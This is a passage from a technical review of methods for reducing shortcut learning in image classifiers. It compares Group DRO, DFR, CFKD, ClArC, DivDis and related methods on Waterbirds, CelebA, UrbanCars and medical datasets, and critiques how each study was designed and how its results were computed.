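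The study is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. Tan and colleagues say that their datasets mix poor image quality, class imbalance and spurious correlations, so they can't attribute the gaps to any one cause. They also define groups by the attribute alone, which gives two groups on Waterbirds instead of four. Landbirds are 78% of the test images on each background, so a network that recognised every landbird on land but only 60% of the waterbirds there would score 91% on land. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups would be 60% or less. Augmentation may therefore have reduced gaps that shortcuts did not cause. Flips and rotations did worse than weighting when Makar and colleagues tested them on a clear background shortcut.

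Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models without further training. These models had higher average accuracy but still performed unevenly across groups, and larger versions of the same model were at most slightly more even.

A search found no single protocol that covers ERM, Group DRO, IRM and a contrastive method, though one may exist. Yang and colleagues did not test a contrastive method, and Tan and colleagues did not test IRM. DomainBed tests invariant learning, but mostly on changes of style. Müller and Berens compare ways of separating the shortcut from the rest of the representation, but do not include Group DRO or IRM. Correct-N-Contrast has been compared with EIIL and Group DRO mainly by its inventors, so its lead over other methods that infer groups still lacks an independent check under a shared protocol. Combining the results of Yang and colleagues with those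 of Tan and colleagues would not provide one, because their tasks differ even on CelebA, where the first study predicts blond hair and the second wavy hair.

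## When counterexamples are few or absent

Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples for training, and half of its validation images are counterexamples. A hospital with a small dataset may have only a handful. Delzer and Bender simulated this by cutting four datasets down to 800 training and 200 validation images each. Every small group had eight training images and two validation images, and the correlation was as strong as the strongest that Müller and Berens tried. They also used Follicles, a medical dataset that was already small and skewed.

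| | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether the hair is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether a tissue sample contains breast cancer metastases | Hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow | Size of the follicle |

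The four reduced datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of each class, which leaves two small groups. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of one class and 50% of the other. A classifier that used only the shortcut would be right on 74% of the asymmetric images, so a network has to learn something about the core feature as well. Follicles has 1,507 images, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

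For each version, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to repair it. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 counterexamples, but its accuracy on the worst test group was 1.8%.

### Suppressing a direction or editing the images

Delzer and Bender compared DFR and Group DRO with three methods based on tools for explaining a network's decisions. Two of them, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC (ClArC stands for class artifact compensation), estimate a direction v in the representation that corresponds to the shortcut. They can do this by taking the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with different shortcut values, or by measuring how each coordinate varies with the shortcut label. Either way, the images should all come from one class, because the shortcut is correlated with the core feature across the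 whole dataset and v would otherwise contain some of both.

P-ClArC then gives every image the same value along v. With a for an image's representation at some layer, z for the average representation of images without the shortcut, and v scaled to length 1, it replaces a by

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

If an image with a watermark has a value of 5 along v, and images without one average 1, its new value is 1. The later layers can no longer use this direction, and a short round of training adapts them to the change.

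RR-ClArC leaves the representation as it is and trains the network not to respond to v. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

where f(a) is the network's output. The term in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the representation moves along v. A rate of 3 costs 9λ, and a network that ignores the direction pays nothing.

Both methods depend on finding the right direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can detect a concept with high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with it. The risk of finding the wrong direction is probably greater here, because a class in the symmetric data has 392 training images with one shortcut value and only eight with the other. If most of those eight faces were in bright light, v could partly represent lighting.

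Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new counterexamples instead, and needs no shortcut labels. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the same images as the classifier.
2. Use it to edit each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher, either a person or another network, whether the true label has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the data with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
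5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a classifier for Waterbirds relies on the background. The smallest edit that changes its prediction for a gull on a lake may be to replace the lake with a forest. The teacher still labels the image a waterbird, so the dataset gains a waterbird on land. If the edit turned the gull into a sparrow, the teacher's label would match the classifier's new prediction, and the image would not be a counterexample to the shortcut.

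Feedback accuracy, the share of edits on which the teacher and classifier agree, is also used to decide when to stop. It should rise as the classifier stops relying on the shortcut, and unlike worst-group accuracy, it can be computed without knowing the groups.

### Results

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. All methods except CFKD had correct shortcut labels. The last row is the unweighted mean of the nine results.

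| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
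| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. They rank methods mainly by average group accuracy. CFKD came first on that measure in six of the nine cases and beat RR-ClArC by 5.1 points on average. On worst-group accuracy, it came first in only four cases and led by 2.9 points.

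The exception is asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. The edited tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, who couldn't identify the cause. Judging these images takes a pathologist, so such a failure is hard to diagnose and fix.

DFR had almost no effect on symmetric Squares but had the best score on Follicles, the only dataset where it had more than eight images per group. But the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, and four methods tied at exactly 66.7%, so the worst group in that test set is probably too small to distinguish the methods.

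### How much of the ranking is chance

The table has no error margins, but another experiment in the same study gives an idea of their size. The researchers repeated the comparison with shortcut labels inferred by SpRAy, which maps what influenced the network's decision on each image and groups images with similar maps. SpRAy found no usable labels for CelebA Blond, but its labels for Squares were almost perfect. In the symmetric version of Squares, only about 3 of the 1,000 images were mislabeled, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. In the asymmetric version, with about 7 wrong labels, P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2%. Group DRO's changed by less than three points in both versions.

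Such small changes in the labels should hardly matter, so most of these swings must come from chance in training and in the choice of settings. Chance could also explain most of the gaps between CFKD and RR-ClArC, but the 84-point gap between CFKD and DFR on symmetric Squares is too large to explain this way.

The validation set is one source of this instability. With two images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and each image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A network that classifies 30% of counterexamples correctly has a 0.8% chance of getting all four validation counterexamples of a symmetric dataset right. Among 200 such networks with independent errors, there is an 80% chance that at least one gets all four right, and the researcher would then probably select it.

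P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are most exposed to this problem because they have many settings to search, including the layer where they intervene. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC did best at layer 1 on the validation images but at layer 6 on the test images. With inferred labels on Follicles, the selected RR-ClArC network had an average group accuracy of 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the network it was meant to repair. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, so there was less chance of selecting a network that scored well only by luck.

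### What the design favours

Several choices in the study probably put the older methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally replaces ERM from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to an already trained network so that every method began from the same point. That network had usually fitted all its training images, so the losses Group DRO uses were close to zero. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data to improve.

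DFR works best on held-out images, but the researchers had none to spare, so they reused training images. For the four reduced datasets, they fitted the last layer to 32 images that the network usually already classified perfectly. They also trained the layer without regularisation, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that an L1 penalty mattered even with 532 images. The DFR column is therefore weak evidence of what the method can do with a small but separate balanced set.

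CFKD, however, used information that no other method had. Its teacher was a network trained on an unbiased version of the same dataset, with equal numbers of images in every group. The teacher gave 4,000 judgements per dataset, one for each of four edits to 1,000 images. It stands in for a human expert, who could plausibly classify such images without any training data. But an expert's time is expensive, and it could also be spent labelling new counterexamples for DFR or Group DRO. The comparison doesn't show which use would help more.

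One of the two researchers, Bender, also developed CFKD, so this isn't an independent test of the method. Bender, Delzer and colleagues had already reported a similar comparison in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Most of its figures for the symmetric datasets and Follicles are identical to those in the 2026 paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. However, DFR's average group accuracy went from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17 and from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles, which shows how much a baseline's results depend on its implementation.

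The 2025 paper does contain useful checks on CFKD. On a version of Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the trained network did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. This shows that wrong judgements do harm, but not how much the extra images contribute on their own. A better control is to let the same generative model vary the images without a teacher. That raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1% on Smiling, compared with 79.6% for CFKD, and had no effect on CelebA Blond, Camelyon17 or Follicles.

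The editing procedure matters as much as the teacher. Bender and colleagues tested CFKD with three older editing procedures in place of their own. On Camelyon17, none of the three improved on the uncorrected network, whereas their own raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%.

Training from scratch may also exaggerate CFKD's benefit. With a ResNet-18, CFKD beat DFR on Camelyon17 by 6.8 points. With UNI, an encoder pretrained on tissue images, its lead was 2.3 points after fine-tuning the encoder and 1.6 points with a linear classifier on top.

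### Why perfect correlation leaves the answer open

Now suppose that Waterbirds loses all its 240 counterexamples. Write s(x) for the label that the bird's shape indicates in image x, and b(x) for the label that the background indicates. In each of the remaining 4,555 training images, both match the recorded label:

s(xᵢ) = b(xᵢ) = yᵢ

Every weighted training loss has the form Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). For any choice of weights, the loss is the same whether f is s or b, because the two predictors agree on every training image. Group DRO can't distinguish them either, since both are perfect on the two remaining groups. Importance weights are undefined for the missing groups, and DFR has no counterexamples with which to balance its held-out set.

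More images of the same kind don't help, and neither does ordinary validation. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, express this with the set of all predictors whose average loss on the training distribution is at most some small ε:

F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }

Any two predictors in this set give almost the same answers on images from that distribution, including images not used in training. If the correlation is perfect, the set contains both the shape predictor and the background predictor, even at ε = 0.

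When few or no labelled images separate the shortcut from the intended feature, simplicity bias usually leads the classifier to learn the easier of the two. Information about which one to use has to come from outside the labelled images.

The problem is less severe if only one group is missing. Suppose the data contain landbirds on both backgrounds but waterbirds only on water. The background predictor gets the landbirds on water wrong. But a classifier that answers "waterbird" only when an image contains both a waterbird and water still fits every training image, and it fails on every waterbird on land. The ClArC methods were designed for this case. They can find the direction for the background from the landbirds alone, assuming that the same direction represents the background behind a waterbird. If both groups of counterexamples are missing, no class contains both backgrounds for these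 methods to compare.

### Training classifiers to disagree

DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, first learns several predictors that fit the training data and then uses a few labels to choose one. It also needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut doesn't always match the correct label.

The network has one encoder and, by default, two last layers, called heads. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

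L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled images. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled images, and R(fᵢ) keeps head i from giving nearly all of those images the same label.

Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. If one head used the background and the other always gave the opposite answer on the unlabelled images, they would disagree completely while using the same feature. Their mutual information would be 0.69 (with natural logarithms and equally common labels), the same as for two identical heads. If the unlabelled images contain every combination of bird and background equally often, a shape head and a background head make independent predictions, so their mutual information is zero.

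To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, obtain labels for the top few, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. With two classes, exactly one of two heads is right on any image where they disagree. If the better head is right on 80% of those images, one label identifies it 80% of the time and five labels identify it 94% of the time. A person could also choose a head without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each head uses.

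On Waterbirds without its counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Training two networks independently and choosing the better one by the same procedure gave 36.0%, presumably because both networks relied on the background, so neither was a good choice. With four labels, DivDis also did better than DFR or ERM with 128 labelled images from the new distribution, although neither of those methods used the unlabelled images.

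"Diversify and Disambiguate" also reports a test on images that stack digits on photographs of cars and trucks, as Shah and colleagues had done, with the photograph as the core feature. When digit and photograph were perfectly correlated in training, ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than chance on images without the correlation, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One label was enough to choose between the DivDis heads. This test is harder than Waterbirds, since a new last layer could not recover the core feature from an ERM network when Kirichenko and colleagues tried it. Pushing a second head away from the digit seems to make the encoder learn features that it would not otherwise learn.

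### Where the unlabelled images come from

In the Waterbirds experiment, DivDis used the standard validation set as its unlabelled images. Half of these are counterexamples, so it saw hundreds of them. If the background still matched the bird in 95% of the unlabelled images, a perfect shape head and a perfect background head would have a mutual information of 0.49, and the penalty would favour some other pair of heads. At 100%, the two heads would agree on every unlabelled image, so the penalty could not distinguish them from two copies of the same head.

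This may be one reason DivDis did worse on CelebA, where hair colour and gender are correlated in the validation images too. On the ordinary versions of the datasets, which have counterexamples in the training data, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds but only 55.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. But DivDis was much less sensitive to the choice of settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, DivDis still reached 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

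The encoder also has to suit the unlabelled images. In 2023, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reported that the best learning algorithm for such methods depends on the unlabelled data, and vice versa. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, the second-best choice could lower accuracy by 20 points. Training more heads did not solve the problem, even though a larger set should be more likely to include the right one.

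Like DivDis, which was developed at the same time, *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains an ensemble to disagree on images from outside the training distribution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that needs no separate set of such images. If shape and background are perfectly correlated, though, the shape and background predictors agree on every training image, so rewarding disagreement on those images can't separate them without making at least one less accurate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses perfect correlation by learning several rules that fit the training data and encouraging them to disagree on only some of the new inputs.

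If no suitable images exist, a generative model may be able to make them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca et al., 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on correlated features can produce new combinations of them at certain stages of its training. The paper uses these images to make the classifiers in an ensemble disagree, and reports results on par with methods that collect additional data. Such images can show that shape and background are separate features, but choosing between the resulting classifiers still takes some knowledge of the task, because the images don't show which feature the label refers to.

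CFKD gets that knowledge from its teacher. When the teacher classifies a smiling person with a faint watermark as still smiling, it in effect labels a counterexample. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD still worked on both Squares and CelebA Smiling when the correlation was perfect, a setting in which DFR and RR-ClArC could not be used. As the correlation increased, CFKD's accuracy stayed almost constant on Squares and was somewhat less stable on Smiling.

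The CFKD experiments did not include a perfect correlation on tissue images, where the necessary edits are harder to make. A generative model trained on data in which cancer always appears with one hospital's colour cast may change the cells whenever it changes the colour. The teacher would then agree that the label had changed, and CFKD would discard the image without gaining a counterexample.

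## When the wrong attribute is labelled or there are several shortcuts

Most experiments so far involved one shortcut that the researchers had built or chosen. Someone who audits a real classifier usually starts from a gap in accuracy, for example between men and women. The attribute that separates these groups may not be the shortcut, so labelling it and applying Group DRO or resampling may target the wrong attribute.

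### A gap along one attribute, caused by another

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the classifier used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them at different rates. Balancing the test data for drains and wires made accuracy equal across the sexes.

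The researchers built the same structure into four datasets, each with a binary label, a shortcut A and a second attribute S.

| | Label | Shortcut A | Second attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments (text) | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

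The shortcut A matches the label in 95% of images with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. A network that used only A would therefore have a 15-point accuracy gap across S but none across A, because it would be right on 87.5% of images with either value of A. The ERM networks showed a weaker form of this pattern on validation data with the training correlations, where their accuracy differed by 2.9 to 11.6 points across S and 0.5 to 5.8 points across A. Their overall accuracy was 9 to 25 points lower on test data without the correlations.

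Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with four methods and up to 15 ways of forming groups. Group DRO and resampling reweight the images. DomainInd gives each group its own last layer on a shared encoder, and CFair aligns the groups' representations within each label. For Group DRO and resampling, the table shows accuracy for the value of S where the classifier does worse and the accuracy gap between the two values, averaged over the four datasets.

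| Groups formed from | Lower accuracy | Gap across S |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| S and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| A | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| A and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| A, S and label | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random assignment | 69.3% | 7.5 |

Groups that included A and the label reduced the gap across S the most. For DomainInd and CFair, which need both labels in every group, groups formed from A alone usually worked best. Groups formed from S lowered AUROC in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset, by up to 0.14. The researchers report no effect in four others, which leaves two unaccounted for.

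The harm from S in the table is small, about one point with a standard deviation of more than two. The resampling weights can't be the cause, because S splits the data in half and is independent of the label, so resampling by S leaves every image's weight unchanged. Random groups did equally badly, and the researchers suspect that the methods are worse than ERM when the data distribution stays the same. The settings may also have contributed. The researchers tuned them for ERM, with a weight decay of at most 0.0001, while Group DRO and reweighting usually need much stronger weight decay.

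### How close reweighting can come to unbiased data

To explain which groups help, Alloula and colleagues calculate how close the reweighted data can come to an unbiased distribution U, in which all eight combinations of label, A and S are equally common. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For reweighted data W it is

KL(U ‖ W) = Σⱼ Uⱼ log(Uⱼ / Wⱼ)

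The two labels are symmetric here, so four kinds of image are enough for the calculation. Each should make up 25% of the data, but the original shares are 47.5%, 2.5%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is therefore

¼ [log(25/47.5) + log(25/2.5) + log(25/40) + log(25/10)] = ¼ (−0.64 + 2.30 − 0.47 + 0.92) = 0.527

The largest term comes from the rarest images, those with S = 0 and a misleading shortcut. The next table repeats the calculation for different groups. (The paper prints U and W in the opposite order, but its figures match this version.)

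| Groups balanced | S = 0, A matches | S = 0, A misleads | S = 1, A matches | S = 1, A misleads | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or S and label | 47.5% | 2.5% | 40% | 10% | 0.527 |
| A and label | 27.1% | 10% | 22.9% | 40% | 0.113 |
| A, S and label | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Balancing by A and the label gives the counterexamples half the weight, but most of them have S = 1. A network could then follow A when S = 0 and predict the opposite of A when S = 1. It would classify 67% of the weighted data correctly without using the core feature. Including S in the groups prevents this.

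AUROC was higher for groupings with lower achievable divergence (absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97). However, nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlation mostly repeats the finding that groups need to include both A and the label. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing the shortcut and the test distribution, so it can't identify an unknown shortcut.

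### Errors in the group labels

Alloula and colleagues also corrupted 1% to 50% of the group labels while keeping the class labels correct. Group DRO and resampling got worse once the noise exceeded 10%, but they still beat ERM. DomainInd was sensitive even to low levels of noise.

Resampling tolerates so much noise because the counterexamples keep much of their extra weight. In the researchers' calculation, each corrupted label is drawn at random in proportion to the original group sizes. With half of the labels corrupted, resampling still gives the counterexamples 31% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% in the original data and 50% with perfect labels. This noise is mild because only one draw in eight puts an image into a group of counterexamples. If the draws were spread evenly over the four groups, the counterexamples would get only 17%. Evenly spread noise did more damage in the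 Colored MNIST test of Correct-N-Contrast, where real counterexamples were also much rarer.

Splitting the groups further made no significant difference, whether the A-and-label groups were halved at random or gender and religion in the text data were divided into finer categories. Dividing an attribute such as age into narrower bands should therefore do little harm, as long as each band has enough examples to estimate a loss.

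### Two shortcuts in one dataset

Labelling a real shortcut can also backfire if there is a second one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car appears against an urban or country background, next to an urban object such as a fire hydrant or a country object such as a cow. The background and the object each independently match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Both match in 7,220 images, only one matches in 760, and neither matches in 20.

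ERM recognised the car with 97.6% accuracy when backgrounds and objects appeared in the same proportions as in training. Accuracy fell to 82% when only the background was misleading, 86% when only the object was, and 28% when both were.

The next table shows how methods performed with labels for both shortcuts or for only one. Each cell gives accuracy with a misleading background, with a misleading object, and with both, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report.

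| | Both labelled | Background labelled | Object labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (labels for validation only) | 82 / 86 / 28 | 83 / 87 / 29 | 82 / 87 / 29 |
| Group DRO | 81 / 88 / 75 | 92 / 69 / 40 | 64 / 95 / 41 |
| Group subsampling | 66 / 71 / 65 | 94 / 56 / 57 | 33 / 96 / 31 |
| DomainInd | 87 / 88 / 89 | 97 / 68 / 70 | 58 / 97 / 58 |
| DFR | 79 / 83 / 45 | 88 / 84 / 39 | 78 / 89 / 33 |

When only one shortcut was labelled, every method reduced reliance on it and increased reliance on the other. Balancing by background leaves the object's 95% correlation in place, so the model can still easily lower the loss by using the object. Subsampling by object caused the largest increase in reliance on the other shortcut, the background. It keeps only 800 images, which cuts the number with a misleading background from 400 to about 40.

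Accuracy when both cues were misleading still improved in every case, though only slightly for some methods. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore show only improvement, even though some networks became much worse when just one cue was misleading. This is why Li and colleagues report the cases separately.

Labelling both shortcuts avoids most of the problem but leaves very small groups. Subsampling all eight groups keeps about 80 images, which explains its low accuracy throughout. With a third independent shortcut at a 95% correlation, all three would be misleading in only about one training image in 8,000.

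### Inferred groups and general-purpose augmentation

Methods that infer groups from a first network's errors had a similar problem, because the shortcut they reduced depended on when that network stopped training. With EIIL, stopping the first network after one pass gave 91% accuracy with a misleading background and 71% with a misleading object. Stopping it after two passes gave 74% and 89%. Just Train Twice showed the same reversal.

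Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which ERM learns the shortcuts. After one pass, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This explains the first result well, but it is less clear why stopping after two passes favours the object so strongly when the network relied on both cues about equally.

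General-purpose augmentation was no safer. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered accuracy from 82% to 52% when the background was misleading. The paper also counts much smaller changes as increased reliance, but each of these accuracies comes from about 125 test images, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs, needs no information about shortcuts. It raised accuracy to 61% when both cues were misleading, higher than with either EIIL or Just Train Twice, but did not reduce reliance on the background.

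### The ImageNet watermark

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation ones do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. The rise is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because a watermark can also lower accuracy by covering part of the object. The CLIP models they tested gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and CLIP's web training data also contain watermarked cartons.

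They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at three shortcuts: the watermark, texture and background. Changing the texture of training images reduced reliance on texture but increased the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three images. Most of the other side effects were also small. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

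### One last layer for each shortcut

The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, requires knowing what the shortcuts are and how to edit them, but no shortcut labels for training. It works as follows:

1. Create one augmentation for each shortcut, such as swapping backgrounds between classes.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of augmented image, and another on the original images, all with the same encoder.
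3. Train a further classifier to recognise which augmentation, if any, an image has received.
4. For a new image, combine the outputs of the last layers, with more weight on those whose augmentation the image resembles.

The separate layers help because one augmentation can interfere with another. For example, changing an image's texture can make its watermark stand out more. If training also updates the encoder, the classifier in step 3 does not affect those updates, because it would otherwise teach the encoder to represent the shortcuts.

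On UrbanCars, the ensemble reached 95% accuracy with a misleading background, 94% with a misleading object and 91% with both, slightly better than DomainInd with labels for both shortcuts. When the shortcuts appeared in the same proportions as in training, the ensemble reached 96.7% accuracy and DomainInd 89.0%. But swapping backgrounds and objects between classes creates counterexamples directly, and it requires masks that show where the car and the object are. Such edits are much harder to make for a shortcut like a patient's age.

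On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced reliance on all three shortcuts. Adding the watermark lowered its accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 25.4 for ERM. A single last layer trained on all the augmentations lost 6.7 points but relied more on texture than the ensemble in one of two tests. Averaging the separate layers without the classifier from step 3 led to a drop of 17.8 points. Much of the ensemble's benefit therefore depends on choosing the right layer for each image.

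### Choosing among many labelled attributes

A hospital may record dozens of attributes for each image without knowing which of them are shortcuts. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends the causal regularisation of Makar and colleagues to this situation. In its example, a model diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Camera quality directly affects the photograph, so it can be a shortcut. A patient's sugar intake probably affects the photograph only through the disease, so the method can ignore it.

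They keep an attribute only if it passes two tests:

- It is still related to the disease once all the other attributes are known.
- It is still related to the image once the disease and all the other attributes are known.

The second test is unreliable on raw images because they have so many pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the attributes from the image. They then run the test on the other half, using the network's short list of predictions in place of each image. This requires every real shortcut to be highly predictable from the image.

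These tests give sensible results in the setting of Alloula and colleagues. If only S is labelled, S fails the first test because it is independent of the class label, so no correction is made. If A is labelled too, S becomes informative about the class label once A is known, because A is more reliable for one value of S. Both attributes then pass, and balancing by both was the best option in the earlier table.

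The next step is to compute weights. With many attributes, or continuous ones such as age, it is no longer possible to count the images in each group. Zheng and Makar instead make a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, and train a classifier to tell shuffled examples from original ones. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose a combination of label and shortcut makes up 5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled data. The ideal classifier gives η = 25/30, so the weight is 5. This matches the weight that P(y)P(v)/P(y, v) gave for counterexamples at 90% agreement.

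They also replace the MMD penalty with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the dependence between the representation and all the selected attributes together. HSIC can handle attributes that are continuous or have many values, without a separate MMD term for every pair of values.

In a version of Waterbirds with 12 labelled attributes, only the background and artificial black patches affected the image. The method picked exactly these two in all ten repetitions. When the second test used raw images, the method found both only once. The full method had the highest AUROC when the researchers reversed both correlations, and it did better than applying the same penalty to all 12 attributes. The overlap condition is much easier to meet after selection, because two binary attributes and a binary label have only eight possible combinations, compared with 8,192 for all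 12 attributes and the label.

The training correlations were mild, with agreement of about 75% for the background and 65% for the patches. The second experiment, on retinal photographs, had only one attribute, so it did not test the selection. With the correlation reversed, AUROC was 0.72 for the full method, 0.69 for ERM and 0.68 for weighting alone. The difference may be chance, since the standard error of the 0.72 was 0.026, although the paper describes the result as vastly better. All three methods scored at least 0.91 at the training correlation, so the full method still relied heavily on the shortcut.

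### Finding a shortcut before removing it

These tests can't include an attribute that nobody has recorded. Zheng and colleagues argue that group labels also miss subtler cues, such as particular pixels that a network relies on, so ShortcutProbe searches the network's representation instead. Discovering shortcuts automatically as a first step towards removing them has had mixed results, including with SpRAy in Delzer and Bender's experiments. Li and colleagues tested DebiAN, which infers shortcut labels while training the corrected network, and found that its accuracies on UrbanCars were almost the same as ERM's.

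In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for the image regions through which a known attribute affects a classifier. They compare three networks: the one being audited, one that predicts the attribute, and a reference network trained to predict the label on roughly balanced data. A region counts as evidence of a shortcut if the audited and attribute networks treat it similarly and the reference network's treatment of it does not account for that similarity. They sort the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns per dataset.

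They then use these patterns to correct the audited network without retraining it. At each location, they multiply the network's internal features by (1 − s)(1 + t), where s measures evidence of the shortcut and t evidence of the task, both from 0 to 1. This sets the features to zero where s = 1 and doubles them where s = 0 and t = 1.

Five rounds of correction on a vision transformer reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 41.6 to 23.9 points on Waterbirds and from 36.9 to 16.6 on CheXpert. On three other datasets, the gap shrank by 6.5 to 9.8 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But the reference network had a smaller gap than the corrected network on all five datasets, with only 6 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CheXpert. Anyone with enough balanced data to train the reference network would do better to use it directly.

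The method also needs labels for the attribute and handles one attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidate attributes with a separate search for images on which the classifier fails, then examining each in turn. They have not tested this combination. The UrbanCars results suggest that if auditors also corrected the attributes one by one, the classifier could rely more on the shortcuts they had not yet corrected.
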